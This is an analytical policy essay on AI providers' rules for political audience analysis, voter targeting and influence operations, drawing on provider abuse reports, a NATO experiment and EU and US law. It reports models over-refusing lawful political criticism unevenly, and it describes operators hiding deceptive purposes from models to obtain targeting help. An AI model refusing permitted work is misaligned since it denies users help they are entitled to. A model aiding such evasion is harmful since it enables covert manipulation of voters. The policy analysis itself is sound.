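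The scarcest input may also be an established audience, which no model can supply. Of the operations Anthropic described in September 2026, those whose material ran on state media had the widest authentic reach. A radio station that already has regular listeners has less need for a model's help in finding an audience.

### Replacing the analysts

An operator who wanted to sort a country's voters by religion and grievance used to need statisticians, or the money to hire a firm that employed them. AI models can now do much of this work. Anthropic found that an Istanbul company had used Claude to build a system for targeting voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies. *Social-HUMINT* (2026), which describes an AI system for intelligence analysts, lists analyzing people's networks among the tasks language models could support. The evidence from hacking is stronger. Anthropic reports that individuals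 have sustained campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

It is less clear that AI has given poorly funded operators analytic help they previously lacked. Anthropic's remark about work that would otherwise need a staffed office applies most directly to three Iranian state propaganda bodies, which could presumably have found the staff. The operator who seems most like an amateur in the same report is a single person in a rural district of Bangladesh, who used Claude mainly to mass-produce fake headlines and stories.

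Some well-funded operators can also do without American providers. Hybrid CoE, a European centre that studies hybrid threats, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) that China-linked actors can already use domestic AI to gather data and target individual users. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using generative AI to build operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. Russia-linked actors, according to Hybrid CoE, rely on tools from the open market and can't devote significant resources to developing their own. A restriction would therefore hinder Russia more than China, provided that those tools are services like ChatGPT and not models anyone can download.

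In open politics, the same premise is an argument against restriction. Harper conceded that AI could help challengers contact voters more cheaply and compete with well-funded incumbents. If a provider refuses to sort voters for any campaign, an incumbent can still pay consultants to do it, while a challenger who can't afford them has no substitute.

### What the provider sees first

Anthropic can often stop an operation before launch, because its systems detect signs of planning and target selection. Early detection is valuable because published content can reveal little. *Content Warfare* (Farooq, 2024) points out that much of the material in influence operations is lawful and subtle, so companies can't stop these operations just by labelling harmful pieces. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates AI-run campaigns, argues that even one account's behaviour is not enough to distinguish real from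 engineered activity, and that investigators need to examine the whole campaign.

All this supports monitoring more than a ban, because a provider can watch for planning without forbidding it. *IO Factory*'s argument supports judging an account's requests together rather than refusing them one at a time. But a ban would let the provider act sooner, without waiting for a later request to reveal the fake accounts.

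The ban might also make it harder for the provider to detect some operations early. An operator who knows that voter sorting gets accounts closed could do it elsewhere and use Claude only for the writing. The Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic already worked much like this. Anthropic concluded from its reused templates and standing instructions that the operators had done most of their planning offline before sending Claude any prompts.

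### Profiling as a harm in itself

Profiling voters can harm them even if no message is ever sent. Suppose a campaign uses a model to guess, from names, addresses and public posts, which of ten thousand voters are devout, in debt or quietly opposed to the government, then runs out of money before it sends anything. Those voters have still lost some privacy, because the campaign now has a list of things they never chose to disclose. Some of the guesses will be wrong, and voters can't correct a file they don't know exists. The campaign might also sell the list or have it stolen.

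This is the best reason to restrict analysis even when the customer is honest. It holds whether or not targeted messages work, so the Knight Institute's doubts about persuasion don't weaken it. It was probably also the main reason for Anthropic's 2025 ban on voter targeting.

The harm can be more concrete than a loss of privacy. Harper gives the example of Eagle AI, software that analyses voter registration records and submits challenges in bulk to try to remove eligible voters from the rolls. Its users can harm voters without trying to persuade them of anything.

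Some influence operators also keep files on people for purposes that endanger those people more than propaganda does. The Central African operation tracked opposition politicians, and its operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, but Claude refused. In another case in the same report, Anthropic found profiles listing Iranians' arrest histories alongside a cloned account that someone was using to talk to an activist's contacts.

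Opponents can reply that political parties kept voter files long before AI, and that if such files are harmful, lawmakers should decide who may compile them. Tech Policy Press' *The Mad Men Are Now Math Men* similarly calls for data governance reform in response to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that harvested personal data for political profiling. But limits on harvesting would do little to stop a campaign that obtained its data lawfully from using a model to infer things people never disclosed. Harper's proposed ban covers inference as well as collection for roughly this reason.

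However, the privacy argument applies only to profiles of individuals, whether they are used for political or commercial purposes. It is a good reason to bring back something like Anthropic's old targeting clause, and perhaps to restrict maps of private citizens' friendships. It doesn't apply to a campaign timetable, a ranking of newspapers by readership or a survey showing that renters care about parking, so it gives no reason to restrict campaign planning in general.

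### The comparison with hacking and biological weapons

Providers already refuse to help with the steps that lead up to an attack. Anthropic forbids customers to modify a pathogen to make it spread more easily, as well as to produce or deploy a biological weapon. It also forbids them to look for weaknesses in someone else's computer system without the owner's authorisation, even if they don't break in. The company considers AI's risk in hacking "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain" than in developing attack code alone.

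Some analytic tasks in influence operations closely resemble those in cyber espionage. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group used AI to collect public information and build lists of people to send phishing emails to. An influence operator who asks for a list of persuadable officials is asking for something similar.

The comparison with biology is weak because nobody has a lawful reason to release a pathogen, so a ban on planning its release doesn't hinder honest customers. A ban on planning persuasion would, since persuading voters is lawful and is most of what a political campaign does. The harms also differ in scale. A provider might reasonably refuse many honest biologists to stop one attack that could kill thousands of people, but most of the AI-assisted influence operations that providers have rated reached few people.

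Hacking is a better comparison. Testing a system for weaknesses can be lawful or criminal, and the request may look the same in both cases. Anthropic distinguishes the two by authorisation, so a security firm may search a client's network for holes if the client agrees. No one can authorise a campaign to persuade voters on their behalf. The nearest equivalents are telling voters who is addressing them, which leads to a rule against deception, and asking their consent before profiling them, which leads to a rule on privacy. Neither justifies banning a task for everyone. The comparison therefore supports a ban on planning *deceptive* campaigns, which Anthropic and OpenAI both already have.

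Supporters of task-based rules can answer that providers already restrict plenty of lawful conduct. OpenAI won't let an honest candidate automate her campaign emails, but she can still write them herself or pay someone to. Because persuasion is lawful, restricting it places a greater burden on honest people, but a private company may still decide that the restriction is worthwhile.

The safeguards against hacking also suggest a compromise. Anthropic's real-time safeguards may block requests that its policy allows, but verified security workers can get them adjusted. A provider could likewise refuse voter targeting by default and allow it for campaigns that prove who they are. The council candidate could probably do so with her registration papers, but a tenants' group that formed last week might have none. A ruling party that runs fake accounts would pass easily, because it is a real party.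 The provider would also have to judge which political groups are genuine in every country where it has customers.

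## The case for restricting deception, whatever the task

A rule against deception spares the provider from deciding which political groups are genuine. It restricts any help a model gives to a campaign that uses fake identities, hides its sponsor or simulates public support, and it leaves analysis available to everyone else. A tenants' group formed last week and a ruling party could both ask whom to approach first, but the party would lose that help if it started running fake accounts.

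According to this argument, an influence operation is wrong because it hides who is behind a message. Suppose a bottling company pays for fifty comments against the water treaty under a local news story. Readers who take them for the views of fifty neighbours will give them some weight, but would give them much less if they knew the company had paid for them all. The company has hidden the fact that matters most for judging the comments. Working out beforehand which readers worry about water bills hides nothing from them. If the company then writes to those readers in its own name, they can consider what it stands to gain and disregard the letter.

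On this view, analysis is objectionable whenever it serves a deception, and only then. Sorting voters for the fifty invented locals is as much a part of the scheme as writing their comments, so a provider should refuse both.

### Companies and free-expression groups

Anthropic reached roughly this position by narrowing its political rules. Its earlier ban on advocacy and lobbying, read literally, barred even a parent from using Claude to ask the council for a school crossing. The company dropped that ban in 2025 and its ban on voter targeting in 2026.

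OpenAI follows the same principle for research and planning, though not for matching voters with messages. It argues that help with a campaign's internal work can give people more time to hear from voters.

Deception was also prominent in the industry's early norms. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) quotes a set of best practices under which organisations should prohibit material harm "such as through spam, fraud, or astroturfing", the last two of which depend on deception.

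Free-expression groups support the position less directly. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, studied AI companies' rules on hate speech and disinformation but didn't discuss audience analysis. It accepts that safeguards are necessary and asks that they be clear and proportionate. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was working with the think tank to review how its models handle free expression, so the think tank's support for Anthropic's approach isn't fully independent.

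Calvet-Bademunt, a senior research fellow there, turns these principles into criteria in *Position*, a 2026 conference paper. The criteria come from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. A restriction on speech must be clear enough to follow, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires. *Position* applies them to eight providers' disinformation rules as of January 2026. Many of the prohibitions were vague, the harm they were meant to prevent was often unclear, and providers said little about milder alternatives.

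A ban on sorting voters does well on clarity, because a campaign can tell which requests are forbidden. It does badly on the last criterion if a rule against deception would stop the same operations while burdening everyone else less. Rules on deception can be less clear. Anthropic forbids "false or misleading information" about parties and policies, and campaigners disagree every day about what is misleading. But whether an account belongs to a real person and who paid for a message are questions of fact, so the case for restricting deception is strongest when it focuses on fake identities and hidden sponsors and excludes disputed claims.

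Free expression is relevant even to a request to sort a spreadsheet, because Article 19 protects seeking and receiving information as well as imparting it. Somebody who asks which districts oppose a treaty is seeking information. The Future of Free Speech concedes that human rights law doesn't legally bind companies, and that nobody is sure how it applies to private conversations with a chatbot. So this is an argument about how providers ought to behave, and it gives nobody a legal right to Claude's help.

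### Honest uses of the four tasks

A candidate with thirty volunteers and forty thousand doors to knock on can't reach most of them. Her team sorts the voter file to find people who probably support her but often skip local elections, because visiting firm opponents wastes volunteers' time. It ranks possible endorsers and may find that a retired fire chief matters more to undecided voters than a senator does. It maps which volunteers already know people on which streets, then plans backwards from the day the postal ballots go out. Voters know whose campaign it is throughout this analysis and planning.

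The parents who want a crossing need to do the same work on a smaller scale. They might work out from the published votes of nine councillors that two are undecided, learn that both listen to the head of the local traders' association, and decide to approach her before the budget meeting. A ban on analysis aimed at government decisions would cover all of this work.

Vaccination drives also depend on audience analysis. *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Bertolin et al., 2024), a guide for military communicators, compares military audience analysis with social marketing, which tries to change behaviour for the sake of health, safety or the environment. It warns that age, education and similar categories predict behaviour poorly, and recommends a model that also considers what people are capable of, what their surroundings allow and what motivates them.

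A leaflet about side effects doesn't help parents who miss the vaccine because the bus to the clinic has stopped running. Analysts easily make the mistake of assuming that such parents are worried about the vaccine, because people tend to explain others' behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances, which psychologists call the *fundamental attribution error*. A health department that avoids this error still has to find out which midwives or clergy distrustful parents listen to, and to have enough doses ready when the parents come.

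A hearing-aid company may find that its customers' adult children usually make the first call, and so advertise to them. It might choose video reviewers by how many of their viewers are over sixty, trace which clinics refer patients to one another, and advertise just before the holidays, when families notice a grandparent turning up the television.

A task-based ban that applied only to politics would exempt the hearing-aid company and most vaccination drives, but it would also exempt influence operations on subjects outside elections and government decisions. An operator trying to spread distrust of a vaccine, for example, needs the same study of parents' fears as the health department does. Extending the ban to public opinion in general would deny the operator help with that study, but it would deny the health department the same help.

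Researchers and journalists often need the network map itself. A sociologist who wants to know whether climate activists and their opponents ever read the same sources has to find the few accounts that both camps follow. An influence operator would like to recruit those same accounts. A reporter might map the directors of seven "citizens' groups" that oppose the water treaty and discover that four of the directors work for the bottling company. That analysis exposes a hidden sponsor, so a ban on political network mapping would help protect the deception.

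Anthropic makes some allowance for this. Its surveillance rules exempt journalism unless it serves a purpose they prohibit, and Rijo notes that the November revision also removed journalism from the company's high-risk list.

### Who would lose most

If AI providers refuse to sort voters, the analysis remains legal but costs more. If a consultant charges $10,000 for it, that is 0.05% of a national party's $20 million budget, but more than a council candidate who has raised $6,000 can spend. A group whose language no consultant speaks could not hire one to do the analysis at all.

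Small deceptive operators can't afford the consultant either, so a ban would hurt a two-person troll farm more than it would hurt a state propaganda bureau. Opponents of the ban can point out that parents' groups and council candidates surely far outnumber troll farms, but the harm from one successful operation might outweigh the good done by a great many parents' groups.

Critics of repressive governments might also lose more help than other users, because models already refuse them more often. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, asked ten commercial models in 2026 for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about countries that permit it. Local law can't easily explain the gap, since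 the researchers sent every request from an address in Australia. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or Charles III.

The Oversight Board used few prompts, couldn't identify the cause and didn't test requests for analysis. Even so, its results give reason to expect that a ban on political analysis would lead models to refuse requests the ban doesn't cover, and to do so unevenly.

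There is some evidence on the other side. In 2025 The Future of Free Speech sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models. Seven answered at least 73% of them, and refusals were less common than in a similar exercise the year before. Seven were also more willing to argue a position in the abstract than to write it up for social media. Developers may be able to make models careful about one kind of political request without making them refuse others, though this test covered only writing.

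### An experiment in hostile audience analysis

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence has tested how far a model's analysis could help a hostile campaign. In *AI in Precision Persuasion*, Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts (2024) played an adversary trying to win support for the farmers' protests then under way in Europe. They removed accounts that seemed to belong to coordinated campaigns and kept individual users who didn't support the protests. This left about 679,000 posts from 570 accounts on X, 594 on Facebook and 510 on VKontakte, a Russian social network.

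An OpenAI model grouped the users by attitude and described what mattered to each group. The opponents on Facebook cared about the environment and thought right-wing extremists had hijacked the protests. Those on X complained about economic damage and disruption to daily life. Those on VKontakte also complained about disruption but put more weight on law and order. The researchers concluded that even limited data could give enough insight to write powerful messages for a narrow audience.

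They reported no refusals during the analysis, but some when they asked five models to write the messages. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet declined altogether. OpenAI's and Google's models wrote the messages, including angry ones, and refused only when asked for something offensive and violent. The two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and xAI's Grok-1, never refused.

Supporters of a task-based ban can fairly cite this experiment, because a commercial model did the research for a simulated hostile campaign and safeguards stopped only some of the writing. But the experiment can't show that the research would have changed anyone's mind, because nobody tested the messages on real users. Some of the analysis looks shallow. When the researchers had the model rate each group's agreeableness from −1 to 1, it gave all three groups −0.5. They also warned that the model would estimate users' education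 if asked, even though the posts contained too little evidence for an estimate.

A provider that refused political audience analysis to everyone would have hindered the same project, whose researchers were studying influence operations in order to counter them. Before the simulation, Haiduchyk and colleagues looked for real manipulation on the same subject and found signs of coordination behind an anti-Ukrainian campaign about pesticides. They also used language models to judge the sentiment of posts and to tell individual users from group accounts. A rule against deception might not have permitted the whole experiment either, because the team asked for persuasive posts for a simulated campaign, so the rule would need an exception for research.

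### Influence work by governments

Western armed forces want this kind of analysis themselves. RAND's 2025 report, *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities*, draws on expert interviews and a workshop. It concludes that generative AI could "dramatically improve" the analysis, planning and assessment of American military influence activities. Staff already study audiences and write messages without it, so the improvement would be in speed, quality and scale. The obstacles are mostly administrative: too little training, unclear authority and no department-wide plan. RAND's evidence is based on what practitioners expect, so it is weaker support for a large improvement than a measured comparison would be.

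Whether such work is legitimate depends partly on what it includes. RAND defines an influence activity as any deliberate attempt to affect how people think, feel or behave. A leaflet signed by the US Army fits that definition, and so does a fake local newspaper. RAND describes a Russian campaign that cloned news sites and a Chinese one that used nearly 5,000 fake accounts. It argues that the American military needs to be able to "mount such campaigns where appropriate", and also mentions Ghost Machine, an army tool for deceiving enemy soldiers.

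NATO's stated doctrine is narrower. According to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, its psychological operations use true information attributable to NATO, or to an ally, partner nation or organisation that agrees. A rule against deception would let NATO study an audience for such a campaign, but would forbid the fake newspaper whether the US or Russian government was behind it. The rule is attractive for a company with customers in many countries because the company can judge a campaign's methods without ranking governments.

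The doctrine still leaves room for doubt. If a local partner puts its name on a campaign that NATO designed, the audience sees a real sponsor but perhaps not the one that matters. An authoritarian government that campaigns openly through its embassies also passes the test, however bad its aims.

The objection that democracies need to deceive their enemies may justify a narrow exception for military deception. The law of war permits ruses against enemy forces, and few would blame an invaded country for misleading the invader's troops. But the objection doesn't justify inventing fifty locals to influence civilians in a third country, who have as much reason as anyone to want to know who is talking to them.

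### Manipulation without a false name

An honest sponsor can still manipulate people. A candidate could use a model to find voters who have recently lost a parent in hospital, then send them story after story about patients who died after her opponent closed a ward. If every story is true and carries her name, a rule limited to fake identities, hidden sponsors and simulated support would not prohibit this.

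One reply is to forbid manipulation separately. Anthropic already bars products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour by impairing people's decisions. That rule might cover the grieving voters, but it brings back the vagueness that Calvet-Bademunt criticises. A hospice that writes to the same families for donations also appeals to their grief, and most people would find that acceptable.

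Another reply is that people can answer an open sponsor. A recipient can show the letter to a reporter, and the opponent can explain why the ward closed. This works well for a leaflet that goes to a whole town, but badly if the campaign sends two hundred versions to two hundred small groups, because the opponent can't rebut a message she never sees.

Lawmakers could deal with that by making campaigns publish each version of a message and the audience it went to. This seems the best answer because it would also cover campaigns that employ human analysts. Until a country passes such a law, though, a provider that relies on a deception rule accepts some manipulation that a ban on voter targeting would make harder.

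### When the user leaves the deception out

An operator can also ask for the analysis without mentioning the fake accounts. Models do well when the purpose is plain. In Anthropic's test of 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Both did worse in longer conversations that copied an operator's tactics. A question about which voters fear higher water bills, asked on its own, gives even less evidence of its purpose.

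A ban on tasks has a similar weakness, since an operator can call the voters "customers" and the treaty a "product". But this disguise is harder to keep up, which gives the task-based rule a real advantage. A voter file has columns for party and turnout, and removing them makes the analysis less useful.

Operators who hide the deception from a model do get worse help with some tasks. A model that hasn't been told about the fifty invented locals will plan for a sponsor who speaks openly, so it may suggest a press conference, and its advice on staffing and timing will suit the wrong campaign. But its account of what voters worry about will be nearly as good as if it had been told everything. Operators can therefore evade a deception rule most easily when they want audience targeting, a task OpenAI restricts even for honest campaigns.

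A provider can still enforce the rule after the model has answered. If a social media company traces fake accounts to a customer in March, the provider can close that customer's account for requesting voter research in January, even if the request looked innocent then. The provider can't take the research back, but it can deny the operator help with the next campaign until the operator opens another account.

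## The case for acting outside the model

Rules about tasks and rules about deception both require the AI provider to judge requests. A third position is that the provider is badly placed to do this, and that social media companies, advertising regulators and data protection authorities should do most of the enforcement. They can find out who paid for a message, whose data the sender used and whether the accounts are real. They can also act whether a model or a person did the operator's analysis.

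### What a model can't see

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that the harm in a model's output depends mostly on how somebody uses it, which the model usually doesn't know. Their main example is a phishing email, which may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the hacker has no reason to show the model. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Disinformation raises the same problem, because an operator can have a model summarise news stories accurately and then add the misleading context by hand.

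Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies well to voter analysis, though they don't discuss it. Suppose a user uploads a file of 40,000 voters, with each person's age, district and answer to a survey question about water bills. The user asks the model to group the voters and describe what worries each group. Whether this is harmful depends on facts that aren't in the file.

| What the model doesn't know | Who could find out |
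|---|---|
| Whether the voters agreed to this use of their answers | A data protection authority |
| Who is paying for the messages | An advertising regulator, or the company that sells the ads |
| Whether the senders are real people | The social media company that hosts their accounts |
| Whether influencers who repeat the message took money for it | The same company, if influencers have to declare payments |

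Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attackers use the output, since the model can't distinguish the council candidate from the influence operator. An email scanner can catch a phishing email whoever wrote it. Similarly, a platform can remove fifty fake local accounts even if the operator switched to another model or hired a pollster.

However, a model's lack of context doesn't settle whether it should refuse a request. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a note that a model can't detect whether the person in a sexual image consented to it, yet they think it worthwhile for developers to refuse all such images. They don't think developers should refuse all emails, because honest users would lose too much. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), O'Keefe replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements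 excluding either are unhelpful. Whether models should refuse voter analysis therefore still depends on how much honest campaigns would lose.

The argument is also weaker for AI agents that do much of a campaign's work themselves, because an agent that sorts the voters and then runs the fifty accounts has most of the missing context.

Narayanan and Kapoor have more doubts about a model's ability to prevent misuse than about a provider's. They consider it far easier to review a whole account than to judge each request as it arrives, especially once a live campaign provides evidence of intent. They would require everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Their argument therefore counts against training models to refuse voter analysis, but not against usage policies, which providers need as grounds for closing accounts.

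### Platforms, data and paid influencers

A social media company can recognise fake accounts by their behaviour, even if every post is true and handwritten. In March 2026 the Hungarian news site Telex reported that a network tied to government supporters had used fake or pseudonymous accounts to manipulate Facebook's recommendations, and later to run ads. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a monitoring brief by the European civil liberties group Liberties, describes this case and several others from the campaign for Hungary's election on 12 April.

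Controls on personal data work before anyone posts anything. Without a file of named voters, an operator can still learn from a published survey that renters fear higher water bills, but not which renters to write to. These controls restrict human analysts as well as models. They are less useful against someone who steals the file or builds one from public posts.

Requiring influencers to disclose payments could make influencer ranking less useful to a deceptive operator without restricting the ranking itself. If a popular fishing guide has to tell his followers that a bottling company paid him to attack the water treaty, the company gains less from finding him. Enforcement is difficult, though. TikTok bans political advertising, including paid support from creators, but Liberties found some evidence of secret offers to people with small followings. Public libraries of political ads don't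 usually include influencers' posts, so Liberties suggested a separate public register for paid influencer content.

### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has governed political advertising since 10 October 2025. It covers advertising by or for political actors, and messages from anyone else that are designed to influence a vote or a legislative or regulatory process. A paid campaign against the water treaty would therefore count whether a referendum or the national parliament decided on the treaty, whereas OpenAI's definition of campaigning would cover it only if there were a referendum. Payment can include benefits in kind, so an influencer who praises a candidate in return for a free holiday is probably advertising too. Opinions people express in a personal capacity don't count.

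The regulation allows online political advertisers to use personal data to choose who sees an ad, but only on three conditions:

- whoever controls the data collected it from the person concerned
- that person gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent
- the targeting involves no profiling with sensitive data, such as data on religion, health or political opinions

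A party may send newsletters to its members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, unless it uses their personal data to select who gets which message. That selection is close to what OpenAI forbids its customers to do with ChatGPT.

If the council candidate were standing in an EU country, she couldn't use her canvassing notes to target Facebook ads unless the people in the notes had given that consent. The three conditions apply only online, so they wouldn't stop her from delivering leaflets by hand, though general data protection law would still restrict her notes on people's political views. The regulation restricts how she uses the list to reach people, whether Claude or her brother-in-law sorted it.

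The regulation also requires advertisers to disclose which groups they targeted, what kinds of personal data they used and whether AI helped to target or deliver the ad. Journalists, researchers, election observers and rival politicians can request the same information free of charge. This partly solves the problem of the candidate who can't rebut two hundred messages she never sees, as long as she knows to request the information.

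The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classifies an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to influence the outcome of an election or referendum or how people vote. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers have to meet safety requirements. The Act exempts systems whose output voters aren't directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list a system that optimises the targeting of political ads and a chatbot that argues for a candidate as examples of high-risk AI. Their examples of systems that are not high-risk include those that schedule rallies, choose topics to focus on, predict donations or draft slogans for a party to review. The Commission calls political influencing a legitimate activity and leaves foreign manipulation mainly to other laws.

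These examples exempt most campaign planning but leave audience targeting unclear. A system that steers ads towards indebted pensioners is high-risk, but a system that gives a strategist a spreadsheet of the same pensioners might not be, because the pensioners never see it. *Intentionality Unlocked*, a paper by the European Partnership for Democracy, points out this gap and asks the Commission to treat voter analytics as high-risk whenever the results are used directly in efforts to influence voters. That would be a sensible rule for campaign software, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose provider often doesn't know how the results will be used.

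None of these high-risk duties apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date. EPD expected the Commission to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

European law, however, gives providers a reason to keep some restrictions in their models. Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system stays out of the high-risk category if it has sufficient safeguards against being used to influence elections, such as declining to give voting advice.

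The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also puts duties on the companies that make models. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, agree to assess and reduce four kinds of large-scale risk from their most capable models. One is harmful manipulation, which the code defines to include personalised targeting of large populations or important decision-makers, as well as persuasion and deception. Signing is voluntary, and the code doesn't tell companies to refuse voter analysis. But a company that signs has to assess how much its model would improve an operator's targeting.

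### The United States

American law restricts political targeting much less. The country has no general federal privacy law, and states give campaigns voter rolls that usually show who voted in past elections. Federal election law requires campaigns to put their names on paid ads and bars most foreigners from spending money on American elections, but it doesn't stop campaigns from using personal data to decide who sees an ad. Many states have passed laws on deceptive AI-generated images and recordings in campaigns, but these laws address content, not analysis.

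Constitutional law would make European-style limits hard to pass. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescription records to market to them without the doctors' consent. The Court treated the law as a restriction on speech. A law that required voters' consent before a campaign could use their records would face a similar and probably stronger challenge, since American courts protect political speech more than drug marketing.

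Usage policies therefore matter more in the United States than in Europe. For many American campaigns, OpenAI's ban may be the only rule that keeps them from using AI to match voters with messages. When Anthropic dropped its own ban in November 2026, European campaigns still had to meet the conditions on consent and profiling for online ads, while American campaigns faced no equivalent federal limit.

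### What happened after platforms stopped selling political ads

Europe's experience also shows how a limit on targeting can go wrong. The EU's regulation allowed targeting with consent, but it led two of the largest sellers of political ads to stop selling them there. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta called the new requirements unworkable and said that limits on targeting would make ads less relevant. It stopped accepting political ads in the EU on 6 October 2025, four days before the regulation fully applied. Google had announced in 2024 that it would also withdraw, according to Pulse Z, partly because no reliable database listed every vote in the 27 member states.

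Some political advertisers carried on despite the ban. Liberties reports that a movement linked to Megafon, a network of pro-government Hungarian influencers, placed 183 political ads on Meta's services after the ban and spent at least €200,000. Meta eventually classified 84% of them as political, but many had already reached large audiences, and the movement resubmitted ads with small changes. Meta did worse with 14 parliamentary candidates from Fidesz, then the ruling party. According to a count by the research organisation Political Capital, cited in SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban*, Meta had removed 19 of the 181 ads they placed in January 2026. The ads that stayed up avoided explicit party branding.

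Other Hungarian pages hid which side they were on. In one constituency, some used opposition-style branding and AI-generated videos to promote candidates from two smaller parties against the candidate of Tisza, the main opposition party. Both smaller parties denied any connection with the pages.

Enforcement was imperfect elsewhere too. Tech Policy Press' *EU political ad rules leave elections open to foreign manipulation* describes research in which Cypriot academics found election ads still on sale despite the bans. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that Meta rejected such ads when alerted to them.

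The bans also hurt some parties more than others. Who Targets Me, which monitors political advertising, calculated in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that the far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of political ad spending on the major platforms before Germany's 2025 election, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. The group thinks the loss of ads probably helped shape the later election in Saxony-Anhalt, though the spending figures don't measure how many votes the ads would have won. It blames the regulation for restricting targeting rather than only requiring transparency and checks on advertisers.

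Fact-checkers at the Hungarian outlet Lakmusz judged the shutdown of political ads a net positive, even though Russian-backed disinformation reached Facebook users through ads, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). In *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, Dachwitz (2026) found that campaigns in eastern Germany seemed more varied without political ads, but that recommendation algorithms, which reward populism, had become more important.

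Meta's ban is the closest real example of the task-based rule that some people want for AI models, because it prohibited a political activity for everyone, honest or not. It took a tool away from advertisers who obeyed it but not from those who disguised their ads, as critics of a ban on voter analysis would predict. But Meta enforced the ban poorly. Liberties criticises it for removing ads one at a time and rarely acting against the pages and accounts behind them. Hungary also had no working authority to enforce the EU regulation during the campaign. Better enforcement might have produced a different result.

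Outsiders can't easily tell how well platforms' defences work. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has so far failed to make the defences of advertising systems more transparent. Researchers also lost information when Google banned political ads in the EU, because its public ad library doesn't show ads that broke the ban.

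### Operators who lie about who they are

Advertising law works best on campaigns that give their real names. For three months before a vote, EU advertising services may accept political work only from sponsors who declare that they are EU citizens, foreign residents with a right to vote, or EU companies without foreign control. A covert foreign operator can lie in that declaration. Penalties can reach 6% of a sponsor's annual income or budget, which should worry a political party but not a troll farm in a country that won't enforce the fine. The EU's rules also don't cover the Malaysian election in which an Istanbul company used Claude to target voters.

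Social media companies can remove a covert operator without knowing its real name, but they usually have to wait until it does something on their services. On 30 March 2026, less than two weeks before Hungary's election, someone created a Facebook profile called "Spingler Károly" with a photograph of a Russian businessman. The profile ran at least 34 ads for about €5,000. Meta removed many of the ads, but Liberties reports that at least 6.8 million users had already seen them.

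A platform may have even less to notice when an operator befriends legislative aides one at a time by private message, since each conversation can look ordinary until an aide becomes suspicious. The AI provider may still have seen the planning, and it could investigate the account even if its model had answered every question.

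## How operators have used AI for analysis and planning

Influence operators use AI models for analysis and planning, but seldom for that alone. Seven reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published between June 2025 and October 2026 describe 26 influence operations. None of the 26 operations got analytic help without content help. In 15 of them, the operators got both. In ten others, they got content help, and the company mentions no analysis. In the last case, ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the user mostly had it edit status reports.

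### Sorting the cases

The analytic help was substantial in eight of the 15 mixed cases and slight or hard to classify in the other seven. In one of those seven, the Russian operators who promoted a dubious "expert community" mainly asked ChatGPT for social media posts, but OpenAI found that one of them also repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of what certain Telegram channels were doing. That operator may have been measuring the campaign's progress, or just catching up on channels in languages they couldn't read.

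Internal paperwork doesn't count as analysis here, though some operators produced a lot of it. OpenAI's June 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a likely Chinese group that had ChatGPT write a performance review of the group's operation.

The table lists the eight operations that got substantial analytic help from AI. Anthropic exposed the first four, and OpenAI exposed the other four and gave them their nicknames.

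| Operation | Who ran it, according to the provider | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian election platform | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | 2 |
| Iranian "soft war" campaigns | People working in or for three named state propaganda bodies | 3 |
| Profiling of people inside Iran | People linked to an exiled opposition movement, the MEK; central control likely but unproven | 2 |
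| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | An operator linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates | 3 |
| "High Five" | Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines | 2 |
| "Uncle Spam" | A group in China, institution unknown | 2 |
| "Nine—emdash Line" | A small network, apparently from China | 2 |
| "Fish Food" | People linked to Rybar, a Russian media network | 3 |

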